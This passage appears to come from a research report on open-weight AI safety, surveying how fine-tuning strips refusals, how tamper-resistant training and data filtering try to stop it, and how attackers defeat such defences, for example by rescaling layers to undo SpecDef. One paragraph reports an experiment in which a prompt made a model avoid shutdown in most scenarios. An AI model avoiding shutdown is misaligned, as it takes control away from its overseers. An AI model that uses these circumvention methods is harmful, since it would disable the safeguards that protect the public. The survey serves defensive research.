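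Llama 3.1 405B shows the same thing on a much larger scale. Meta published it in July 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model of this kind. A year later, Teknium, Jin and colleagues retrained it on about 5 million examples, 3.5 million of them with reasoning (*Hermes 4 Technical Report*, 2025). Some of that reasoning came from DeepSeek's R1, which didn't exist when Meta released the weights. The retrained model scored 81.9% on the same competition when it reasoned and 11.4% when it didn't. Both scores are for the retrained model, so the gap doesn't measure the gain from retraining, and the Qwen experiment is the cleaner comparison. The retrained model also scored 57.1, against 21.7 for the original Llama, on a test made up mostly of requests that AI models tend to refuse, where a higher score generally means fewer refusals.

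This took 71,616 processor-hours, or about 16 days on the team's 192 processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, it would cost roughly $215,000. That is too much for most individuals but a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model.

The improvement and the loss of refusals probably have the same cause. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that a thousand examples can't teach a model to reason, so the ability must already have been in the pre-trained weights, and the examples only taught the model to use it. If so, later training of this kind can't bring out an ability that the model never acquired, but nobody knows how to determine that limit from a new model's weights.

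A higher mathematics score doesn't show that a model is more useful for making weapons, although the Qwen model also improved from 49.0% to 59.6% on a test of advanced questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In the Llama case, the extra ability probably added almost no danger. By then anyone could download an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which scored 86.5% on the mathematics competition, so an attacker had little reason to use the old weights. Late gains would matter more if newer open models were safer than older ones, either because developers had learned to leave dangerous knowledge out or because governments had stopped them from publishing the strongest models. The most dangerous open model might then be one from several years earlier that people had kept improving.

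### What a test on release day can show

A safety test on the day of release measures what the testers can get out of a model with the methods they have. Someone who tested the Qwen model before the reasoning experiment would have correctly reported a score of 27% on the competition. Half an hour of training then made that figure badly out of date. Test results for closed models also go out of date, but their developer can repeat the test when a new method appears and then tighten the filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can repeat the test too, but can do far less about the result.

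Toh and Jain go further and argue that evaluating a released model reveals little about the versions that other people make from it. This criticism is fair for tests that leave the model's safeguards in place, but less so for tests in which the developer first tries to remove them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such a test shows quite a lot about what attackers could do with the model at the time. But few developers run these tests, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported one before release.

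Even a good test of this kind can underestimate what attackers could achieve, because the testers' attack may be weaker than the best one available. Most testers also try only fine-tuning, although several other kinds of modification weaken safeguards too. A careful developer would therefore leave a margin between what its testers achieved and the level of ability it considers dangerous, but no one knows how wide that margin should be. Casper and colleagues say that open models' hidden room for improvement, which they call a capability overhang, is not well understood. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers at least report the extra uncertainty when they estimate the risk.

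Much of what would make such tests reliable is still missing. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, in five groups:

- **Training data.** For which harms does it help to leave text out? How can developers do this across languages and enormous collections of text, and can a dangerous ability emerge from harmless text anyway?
- **Training methods.** Can developers make a model forget something for good, or change a specific belief without side effects? Can they stop it from using dangerous information that it looks up?
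- **Tests that include tampering.** What should a standard test look like, and which modifications should it cover? How can testers find the strongest attacks, and how can anyone check thousands of altered models?
- **Staged release.** Can a developer split a model between the user's computer and its own without attackers reconstructing the missing part, and without making it too slow? Could special hardware or encryption do the job instead?
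- **Tracing.** How can researchers tell which model a copy came from, and what people have done to it since?

Solving the first three groups of problems would weaken the removal premise. Staged release delays the point at which a developer can no longer take a model back, and tracing helps people find out what happened afterwards. None of the 16 solutions would let a developer recall a model it has fully published.

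### Closed models break too

Supporters of open weights reply that closed models are hardly secure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the experiments that undid Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through a paid service, and fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised its safeguards. The paper concludes that restricting weights addresses one route of attack but not the underlying weakness. Ordinary users have also used popular chatbots to plan mass violence, according to WXXI News, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers still get past current safeguards at a high rate.

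All of this is true. On cost alone, closed models don't come out ahead, since twenty cents is less than $200. (The two models differ, so the exact ratio means little.)

Malicious fine-tuning is easier to detect when a model is closed. The attacker has to send the training examples to the company from an account, then use the altered model on the company's computers. Toh and Jain say that the company can therefore detect such an attack and revoke access, and that with open weights nobody can do either. Detection isn't guaranteed, because attackers disguise their examples and, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, reliably spotting this is an unsolved problem. But the publisher of an open model has almost no chance of noticing an attack unless somebody posts the altered copy.

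The largest difference is that a company can respond when it discovers a break in a closed model. It can close the attacker's account, delete the altered model and change the rules of its fine-tuning service, so the next attacker has to find another way in. Until the altered model is deleted, the company's filters can still check what it writes. A break in an open model needs to happen only once, and it lasts as long as the model is worth using. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

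This advantage depends on the company looking for abuse and acting on it, and on what the attacker wants. A criminal group that relies on a model for months of hacking loses a great deal when the company shuts it out. Somebody planning a biological attack may need only a few good answers, so a ban the following week could come too late, although the company's records could still help the police find them.

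## Training weights to resist modification

A developer who publishes weights can't respond to attacks as they happen, so any defence has to be built into the weights and keep working even when other people modify them. Anyone can undo refusal training in minutes. Researchers have tried to build a sturdier defence by retraining the model toward harm, then adjusting the original weights so that the same retraining would fail or at least take much longer.

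### Rehearsing the attack

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. The gradient is the direction of change that improves the model's answers to those examples, and the learning rate sets the size of each step.

To rehearse an attack, the defender repeats this loop:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how good the copy has become at the harmful task.
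3. Adjust the original weights so that the next copy will do worse after the same treatment.
4. Train the original on ordinary tasks as well, so that it stays useful.

The objective, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

Objective = L(θ) + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ = Attack(θ, D)

Here θ (theta) is the weights the developer will publish. L(θ) is the ordinary loss, which measures how badly the model does at its intended tasks, including answering normal questions and refusing harmful ones. D is a set of harmful examples, and Attack(θ, D) means fine-tuning on them for a chosen number of steps, which produces θ′, the weights an attacker would end up with. R(θ′) is a penalty that is large when the altered weights are good at the harmful task. λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

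The penalty applies to θ′, which the developer discards, but training changes θ. Applying the penalty directly to θ would produce a model that is safe at release but easy to modify afterward.

Calculating step 3 exactly would require tracing each weight's effect through the whole simulated attack, which takes too much computation for a large model. Researchers therefore treat the attack as a fixed shift from θ to θ′. They work out which change would improve θ′ and apply that change to θ.

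The leading early example for chatbots was TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible, it learned to raise the error sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding the model when the attacker's altered copy spread its guesses evenly over all possible next words, as if it knew nothing about the subject. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

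This result depended on how it was tested. Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the wording of prompts or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

### How long the defences last

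The learning rate alone can make a defence look strong or weak. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten earlier defences by counting the fine-tuning steps a model needed to score 60% on a biosecurity test. At the lowest learning rate, a model protected by TAR had reached only 31% after 510 steps. At five times that rate it reached 60% in 126 steps, and at ten times the rate in 66. The same model without protection took 93, 30 and 20 steps at the three rates. TAR therefore slowed fine-tuning by a factor of three or four at the two higher rates, which are the ones an attacker would choose. A model whose makers had filtered its training data resisted fine-tuning for longer.

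In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between developers' results and those of outside testers. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences that other teams have tested withstand only several hundred training steps.

Zloczower and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who simply keeps training. They applied each of six defences to four open models of 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more useful answers to harmful requests. At the highest learning rate, the six protected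 versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected version finished at 0.528.

In the one combination that held, a defence called VAA kept the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But the protected Zephyr answered only 42.5% of general multiple-choice questions correctly before any attack, against 66.4% for the unprotected one. Since guessing would score roughly a quarter, the defence removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

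Some defences instead aim to let the attack succeed but wreck the model in the process. When Zephyr was protected by one of these, CTRAP, an attack raised its harmfulness from 0.03 to 0.52 and lowered its general ability from 57% to 50%, a loss most attackers would accept. The attack on Qwen3 with VAA left a less useful model, with its general score falling from 46% to 26%, about what guessing would give.

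These experiments were limited to a single random seed for each run and six of the fifteen defences the team surveyed. The strongest recent result comes from outside that group. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which trains models against much longer simulated attacks and saves computing time by reusing each one for up to 1,000 defensive steps. After 2,000 steps of attack, a protected model with 1.5 billion weights complied with 18% of the harmful requests in one standard set, against 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. The protected model could still learn mathematics from benign examples about as well as before. The defence took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long to train as ordinary safety training.

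But the attack contained only 200 harmful examples, mixed with 800 mathematics problems, so the 2,000 steps went over the same examples about eight times. The protection weakened as the attack dataset grew, and also when the harmful examples came from a source unlike the one used in the rehearsal. In the worst of these cases, the protected model complied with 71% of requests, against 76% for ordinary safety training. Longer rehearsals helped a lot up to about 300 steps, and less after that.

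Nobody has shown that any of this works on the largest models. Newer approaches aim for mathematical guarantees, and Tse and colleagues describe them as promising but untested at the scale of frontier models. Each step of fine-tuning takes more computation on a model with trillions of weights, which helps the defender, but it is unclear from the experiments above whether the attacker would also need more steps.

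### A proof about slowing training

Most of these defences have no theory to predict how long they will last. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues offer one for a large family of defences, those that try to make harmful training slow. They assume that the attacker trains with gradients, that the loss changes smoothly as the weights change, and that the parts of the network other than its weights can amplify signals only by a limited amount. Their theory does not cover attackers who can afford to train their own model, or to copy the defended one by training another on its answers.

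For the best method that uses only gradients, the standard estimate of the number of steps is:

Steps ≈ √(2Ld² / ε)

Here d is the distance between the published weights and the weights the attacker wants, ε (epsilon) is the error the attacker will tolerate, and L measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change. Where the slope changes sharply, a large training step overshoots and makes the loss worse, so training has to take tiny steps. The defender can do little to increase d, because a pre-trained model is already close to most things one might want to teach it. The defender could also publish weights at which training gets stuck, but such points are rare, hard to find and easy to leave with a little added randomness. The remaining option is to increase L so that the attacker needs more training steps.

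The team's own method, SpecDef, raises L without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the strongest effects of a few layers by a large number, say 10,000, then inserts a new layer after each that divides by the same number. A small change to an inserted layer now has 10,000 times the effect, so a normal training step breaks the model, and a step small enough to be safe may be too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. With SpecDef applied to five layers of an 8-billion-weight model, attempts to retrain the model in biosecurity broke it within about 13 steps on average, at every learning rate tested. SpecDef changed the model's general test scores by a percentage point or less.

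The researchers then prove that an attacker who knows about the trick can undo it by splitting each altered layer into several that share the multiplication. Because 1,000,000 is 100 × 100 × 100, splitting a layer with that multiplier into three leaves each with a multiplier of 100. In the experiment with this split, the model relearned the subject in 100 steps. In the other cases, training worked again when each layer's multiplier was about 300 or less, and failed at 1,000.

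The attacker's model gets larger and takes more compute to train, but the defender gains little by increasing the multiplier. On a small model, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took a model about four times as large, and undoing one of 10 million took one about ten times as large. Making the multiplier 100 times larger therefore made the attacker's model only about 2.5 times larger. Against SpecDef itself, the attacker may not need a larger model, because merging each altered layer with the one that compensates for it restores the original.

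Attackers can use the same kind of rescaling to speed up training. Some of the same researchers showed this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), using a tiny language model that had been made to forget a task. Relearning the task took 280 training steps. After they multiplied one set of weights by 32 and divided a matching set by 32, which left every answer unchanged, relearning took 25 steps. A step count therefore applies only to the weights as the developer published them, and an attacker can convert them to another form with almost no effort.

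Researchers also disagree about whether a large L slows training at all in practice. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees hold only under strong assumptions about the shape of the loss and the size of the steps. Harmful training can still progress quickly where the loss is sharply curved if the gradient at the starting point is large. The paper proposes releasing the model on a plateau, where the harmful gradient is small, as well as making the loss curved.

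The proof is as close as anyone has come to supporting the strong form of the claim that a model cannot be powerful, safe and open. It covers even methods not yet invented, but only if they work by slowing gradient training in the way the theory describes. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues name three directions that it does not rule out: hardware that checks what software is running before running the model, encryption that allows only approved calculations, and compiling the model into a form that is hard to take apart. They also distinguish security, where somebody is trying to break the safeguard, from safety, where nobody is. SpecDef does not guarantee security, but it could stop a user from removing a safeguard by accident.

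### Resisting change and being open

SpecDef blocks all training, including harmless training, which its inventors list as a limitation. This limitation is serious for an open model because people want open weights partly so they can change them. A hospital may want to fine-tune a model on its own records, and a university may want to retrain one in a language that its developer ignored. A model that resists all training is still open in some ways, since people can run it privately and offline without worrying that the developer will withdraw it. But it fails the usual test for open source, which includes the freedom to modify the model for any purpose, and it would prevent much of the research that open weights make possible.

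Resistance to change can also make a model less safe. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* defines steerability as how reliably people can shift a model's behaviour, and separates it into two kinds. Authorised steerability is how reliably builders and legitimate users can get the behaviour they intend, such as stopping when told to. Unauthorised steerability is how reliably attackers can get behaviour that the builders forbid. Safety requires more authorised steerability and security requires less unauthorised steerability, but in an open model both rely on the same techniques. In one experiment, adding a short instruction to the prompt made a 30-billion-weight model show unwanted behaviours, such as avoiding shutdown, in 82% of scenarios. An opposite instruction cut that to 3%.

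If a developer publishes a model that nobody can retrain, and users then discover that it encourages self-harm or deceives the people it works for, those users can't fix it. The developer can't update their copies either, as with any open model. The more strongly a model resists modification, the more important it is that it behaves well when released, and current testing can't establish that it does.

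### Blocking only harmful training

The obvious way to resolve the trade-off is a model that accepts harmless training and resists harmful training. PATCHER partly achieves this, since its protected model could still learn mathematics. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) tries to do it more directly, with a layer intended to cancel the training signal from harmful examples and let the rest through. After further training on harmless data, the model could still tell safe requests from harmful ones. However, the safeguard can fail if the layer misses some harmful examples, because those still produce a training signal.

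An attacker has several ways to get examples through. *TamperBench* (2026), a common set of tests for these defences, includes attacks that mix a little harmful data into a harmless dataset or hide the harmful behaviour behind a trigger. Anyone with the weights can also try removing the special layer, though that might damage the model.

A harder problem is that the same training examples can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses them. Most of what a person needs to know to work with dangerous viruses is ordinary laboratory skill, and a set of virology lessons looks the same whether a vaccine researcher or a terrorist compiled it, so a defence that blocks the terrorist also blocks the researcher. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) names a single ability in advance and examines whether a model can stay unable to learn it,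 even from clean new data, while remaining useful for everything else. This goal is better defined than blocking "harmful" training in general. The approach works best for abilities with few legitimate uses, unlike finding security holes in software, which has many.

### Weights that run but cannot be changed

Another proposal is to let people run a model on their own computers without letting them read or edit its weights. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could do this in principle. A user would hold only encrypted weights, which would be useless for fine-tuning. But according to the steerability paper, a model encrypted this way runs orders of magnitude slower than normal, and the common view is that the technique is impractical for large models today.

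Approved hardware is more realistic. A chip could hold the key to the weights and release it only to software that runs the model without exposing them. This would preserve some benefits of open models, such as letting people keep their data on their own machines. But somebody would have to approve the chips and software, and users would depend on that party much as they depend on the company behind a closed model. Users would also lose the ability to inspect the weights, which researchers need for their work.

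Even if a model's weights resisted all modification, people could still misuse it. They could trick it with cleverly worded requests or train an unprotected model on its answers. Tse and colleagues add that a capable model can use knowledge it never learned in training if someone puts that knowledge in the prompt. An attacker could paste in a textbook chapter instead of fine-tuning on it.

### Is a higher cost worth having?

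Critics of tamper resistance say that the defender must commit to one design before release, while the attacker can study it afterwards, choose the data, learning rate and number of steps, and wait for better methods. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a defender can't succeed by preparing for longer attacks, because the attacker can always train for longer. Attackers can also skip fine-tuning and edit a model's internal signals directly to switch off its refusals, which is another of the attacks in TamperBench.

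The reply is that these protections can be useful without being perfect, as door locks are. Tamirisa and colleagues did not aim to stop anyone who can spend a large fraction of the model's training cost, since that person could train an unprotected model instead. They also suggest that a developer may be failing in its legal duty to take reasonable precautions if its model is easy to turn to serious harm. The steerability paper likewise treats fragile models, which break when someone retrains them, as a deterrent to use alongside other measures.

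Training weights to resist modification can help without making modification impossible, but it has to make modification much harder than current methods do. Once one person strips a model's safeguards and shares the copy, everybody can use it. The training therefore has to deter the most capable person willing to share a stripped copy, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning won't deter that person.

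A safeguard that is expensive enough to break could still give society time to prepare, even though the cost will eventually fall. Suppose that breaking a safeguard costs $100,000 today, and that cheaper chips and better methods cut the cost by three quarters each year. It would cost $25,000 after one year and about $1,600 after three. In those three years, governments could stockpile vaccines and companies could repair software. A safeguard that costs $10 to break would give them no time to prepare, however slowly the cost falls.

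The case for training weights to resist modification is much stronger when the aim is to prevent accidents, such as a law firm weakening a model's safeguards by training it on contracts. No one is trying to remove the safeguards or share a copy without them, so a defence that a determined attacker could break in an afternoon may be good enough.

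## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing text about dangerous subjects before training, which researchers call data filtering. Anyone who strips away the published model's safeguards will then find little dangerous knowledge in it. Making the weights resist retraining, by contrast, guards knowledge that the model already has. Filtering only works if the entanglement premise is false. If a developer can't remove the dangerous ability without losing the model's general power, as that premise holds, a filtered model will be either still dangerous or too weak to be worth publishing.

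### A filter for biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological weapons removed. The models had the same design and the same amount of training text, so differences between them should come from the filter.

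Training sets of this kind contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to check. The team ran a cheap check on everything and a better one on whatever the cheap check caught:

1. A program searches each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had drawn up the list from 24,453 scientific documents about risky biology. A document with fewer than two of these words stays in the training set, and about 92% of documents do.
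2. A small language model reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted material. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. The program drops any document that scores above a set threshold.

Filtering took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the second step used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document that the blocklist caught, which was 8% of the main training text and 9% of a more specialised collection used at the end of training. This crude rule presumably removed plenty of harmless medical advice and news about outbreaks, but the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little.

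### What the filtered models lost

To measure the effect, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what somebody making a biological weapon would need. A model can score well above chance without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. The first leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability the model gives each one as an answer. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

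The researchers found no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 school and university subjects. This is good evidence against the entanglement premise, though it has a couple of weaknesses.

The unfiltered model didn't know much virology either. The team trained it only until it scored 50% on the public test, barely more than it would get by always picking the longest answer, and spent the rest of its budget on filtering experiments. So the result doesn't show how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise become an expert.

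The other is that the general tests left out virology and medical genetics, because they overlap too much with the material the filter removed. The filter separated virology from law, history and physics, which is most of what a developer can't do under the premise, but it didn't separate dangerous virology from useful virology. A vaccine researcher would probably find the filtered model much worse than the ordinary one.

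### Putting the knowledge back

Fine-tuning undoes refusal training quickly because the knowledge is still in the weights. With a filtered model, the attacker has to teach it the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried to do this by fine-tuning their models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens (fragments of text) of the biology that the filter targets. Earlier defences had generally failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted attack better than models with other safeguards in every comparison except one. That attack alters a model's internal signals instead of its weights, and it worked only on the multiple-choice version of the test.

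Filtering also withstood fine-tuning that wasn't meant to remove safeguards. The team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. This soon undid circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful material, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

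The attack's ten thousand steps were more than other researchers had tried, but they took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Somebody planning mass murder could spend a lot more. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) expect that an attacker with substantially more data or computing would recover part of the lost ability, even from a filtered model. The attacker also needs text to train the model on, but most of what a filter removes is published science.

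Fine-tuning a larger model costs more because each step takes more computing. Even so, it is hard to say how long a well-funded team would need to overcome a filter. Filtering is clearly a better safeguard than refusal training, which reporters removed from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes.

The researchers also mixed false biology into the training text, hoping this would work better than only leaving knowledge out. They had a language model rewrite thousands of scientific documents to include errors. Training on these documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real subject afterwards, but it often raised their scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess.

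### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering has to happen before training, and this makes it expensive for a company that also wants an unfiltered model. To offer a full version through its own service and publish a filtered one, the company would have to train two models from scratch. Roland and colleagues designed a way to get both from one training run. Theirs is the research by Anthropic and AE Studio that Dario Amodei mentioned in July as a promising way to reduce the risk of open models. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, and it works like this:

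1. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. The developer adds several much smaller blocks, one for each risky subject. In the main experiment, each small block had a tenth as many neurons as the large one.
2. The developer sorts the training text into general text and one pile for each risky subject.
3. When the model trains on general text, the training program updates the shared weights, meaning everything outside the small blocks. One time in five, it also switches on a small block chosen at random, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
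4. When the model trains on virology, it uses the shared weights and the virology block together. The program always updates the virology block, but it updates the shared weights only half the time. This steers the new knowledge into the virology block.
5. After training, the developer deletes the virology block from every layer and publishes what remains.

The deleted block isn't in the published file, so an attacker can't switch it back on. Some virology still gets into the shared weights, because training on virology updates them half the time. Freezing them more often would isolate the subject better, but the full model would know less virology.

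GRAM builds on selective gradient masking, which Igor Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025. Like that method, it uses a separate optimizer for each part of the network. An optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights, carries over some momentum from earlier steps, so a single optimizer for the whole network could keep changing weights that the developer meant to freeze.

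### How well the blocks contain a subject

Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary one trained on all the text. A score of 1 on a subject means the model is as good at it as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training.

The team started with two million simple children's stories on 48 topics and treated four of the topics as if they were dangerous. On topics whose blocks stayed in place, the model scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.96 for models they trained separately on filtered stories. After the block for deadlines was deleted, the model scored 0.61 on stories about them, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never read one.

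The 0.65 is a rough measure of entanglement. The filtered model had read no stories about deadlines, yet it could predict them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training. Most of the skill is knowing how stories go, and a filter can't remove that without ruining the model.

The next experiment used a model with 800 million weights and real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. One GRAM model, with different blocks deleted, roughly matched five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much computing to train. Deleting a block also removed a subject much more reliably than unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Brief fine-tuning restored most of what one unlearning method had removed.

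The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and with both methods the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew. The researchers suspect that small models spend most of their training learning how language works, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models master this and go on to learn more that is specific to each subject, so they lose more when a subject is missing. If they are right, knowledge becomes easier to separate as models grow, the opposite of what the entanglement premise suggests.

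GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, which matters because any filter for a web-sized collection of text in dozens of languages will miss something. The researchers removed the labels from half the training text. When they filtered, they treated the unlabelled part as general text, as a developer would if the filter had missed it. The filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects that the filter should have removed, so filtering had achieved very little. GRAM scored 0.60. Once a block has started to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text also tends to change that block more than the rest of the network.

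Roland and colleagues describe their research as preliminary and write that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. Their largest model is about 560 times smaller than Kimi K3, and they did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. They fine-tuned the models on only about half a million tokens of forbidden text, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They also don't know whether the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation.

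### Filtering a very large model

In October, Moonshot filtered the training of a model that people would want to use. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's first pass through a huge body of text. Much of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

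*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's findings that the model got steadily better at discovering and exploiting security holes as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text mixed into the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises. It removed both from the training of the version for open release and kept the general programming material.

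The company measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed security holes in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It passes if, within three attempts, it makes the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual protections switched on. The test therefore mostly measures the ability to turn a known weakness into a working attack, which is what criminals do with software that its owners haven't yet updated.

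A version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33%, according to Constantin. The filter therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57.5 percentage points to 48, or by about a sixth.

The filter looks better when we count failures, since the share of tasks the model couldn't solve doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The test may also be too easy to show the full difference, because the unfiltered model already solves nine tasks in ten. The gap might be wider on harder tasks. But a real attacker isn't limited to three attempts.

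There is little outside evidence. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a trial by the security company Hacktron, found that K3.1 Pro failed at the first step of adapting a working attack to a new target, which two closed models managed. NIST, the American standards agency, estimated the hacking ability of even the older Kimi K3 from only 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than in its estimates for other models.

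Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This argument is about how much the release adds to existing danger, not whether the filter makes the model harmless, and it could be right even if the filter had done nothing.

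Moonshot's results are weaker evidence for the entanglement premise than they appear, because the company removed security material only from the later stages of training. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3's weights, so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training. A filter applied from the start might have a considerably larger effect. To test that, Moonshot would have had to train a new model from scratch, which it had an obvious reason not to do.

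The two scores also measure the models as Moonshot trained them, not how quickly someone could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on security exercises. That may be quite quick if the filter mainly withheld practice from a model that already understands software very well.

### Why viruses are easier to leave out than hacking

A filter can only remove an ability that the model learns from text the filter can recognise. Dangerous virology is well suited to filtering because the relevant papers use words that rarely appear together elsewhere, and a model that has never read them can still write contracts, translate novels and debug software.

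Leaving out dangerous knowledge works much less well for hacking. If a program writes past the end of a block of memory, a programmer who wants to fix it has to understand why this happens and what the stray data can overwrite. An attacker needs the same understanding to make the program overwrite something useful. A model that learns from millions of bug reports and repairs will pick up this understanding even if the word "exploit" never appears in them. A developer could remove the repairs too, but the model would then be a poor programmer, and programming is one of the main things people want these models for.

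The GRAM experiments don't show otherwise, even though cybersecurity was one of the subjects that Roland and colleagues separated. Their cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers, while nearly all the ordinary code stayed in the general text. They measured how well a model predicted the wording of such papers, and a model could do badly at this and still be good at breaking into a computer.

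Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to carry out cyberattacks with very little written material, because the model can practise an attack on a test machine thousands of times and get a clear result within seconds each time. Nobody can train a model on virology this way. Growing a virus takes days, a laboratory and hands-on work, so a model's knowledge of virology comes mainly from text.

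Filtering also has limits in biology. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, and filtering out virology hinders an attacker most at the stages that depend on specialist knowledge. Planning, buying equipment and avoiding detection draw on general competence, which the filtered model keeps. Roland and colleagues list entangled abilities first among the limits of their method, and write that clean separation may be impossible with any method when dangerous and desirable abilities overlap a great deal. Such overlap is common in virology.

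### Can a model work out what it never learned?

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, but the model can still read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly when given only the question but well when also given the summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summaries, but an attacker who fine-tuned a model and then supplied the text got past every defence the team tried.

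The researchers reply that an attacker who can find the right paper can read it without help from a model. That is reasonable for their experiment, in which each summary contained the answer, but the argument gets weaker as models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for about a hundred scientific papers at 10,000 tokens each. An amateur with a hundred virology papers usually can't tell which ones matter or why a procedure keeps failing. A model that can work this out from the papers gives the amateur real help, even if its training data included none of them.

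A strong enough model might not even need the papers, because it could work out the missing knowledge from the related science that the filter left in. There is very little direct evidence about this. The small models in *Deep Ignorance* were not trained in long reasoning, so their failure to answer is weak evidence about what a leading model could do.

The closest evidence is a caveat in the GRAM results. As the models grew, the ones without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but they still got better at virology. As an invented example, suppose that deleting the subject sets a small model's knowledge of virology back to the halfway point of its training, and sets a model with 100 times as much training back to the 20% point. The larger model has lost a larger share, but 20% of its training is still 20 times the small model's full training, so it could easily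 know more virology than the small model did before the deletion. Some of that knowledge would come from stray mentions in general text and some from inference, and the GRAM experiment doesn't separate the two.

How much missing knowledge a model can recover by reasoning depends on the field. Reasoning alone can't reveal the result of a particular experiment on a particular virus, so someone must either have recorded it or repeat the experiment. The likely reason for a failed laboratory procedure is easier to work out, because it often follows from general biology. In hacking, a good enough model could rediscover almost anything, because it can examine and test the program it is attacking. Better reasoning will therefore undermine a filter for hacking sooner than a filter for virology, and will probably undermine both to some extent.

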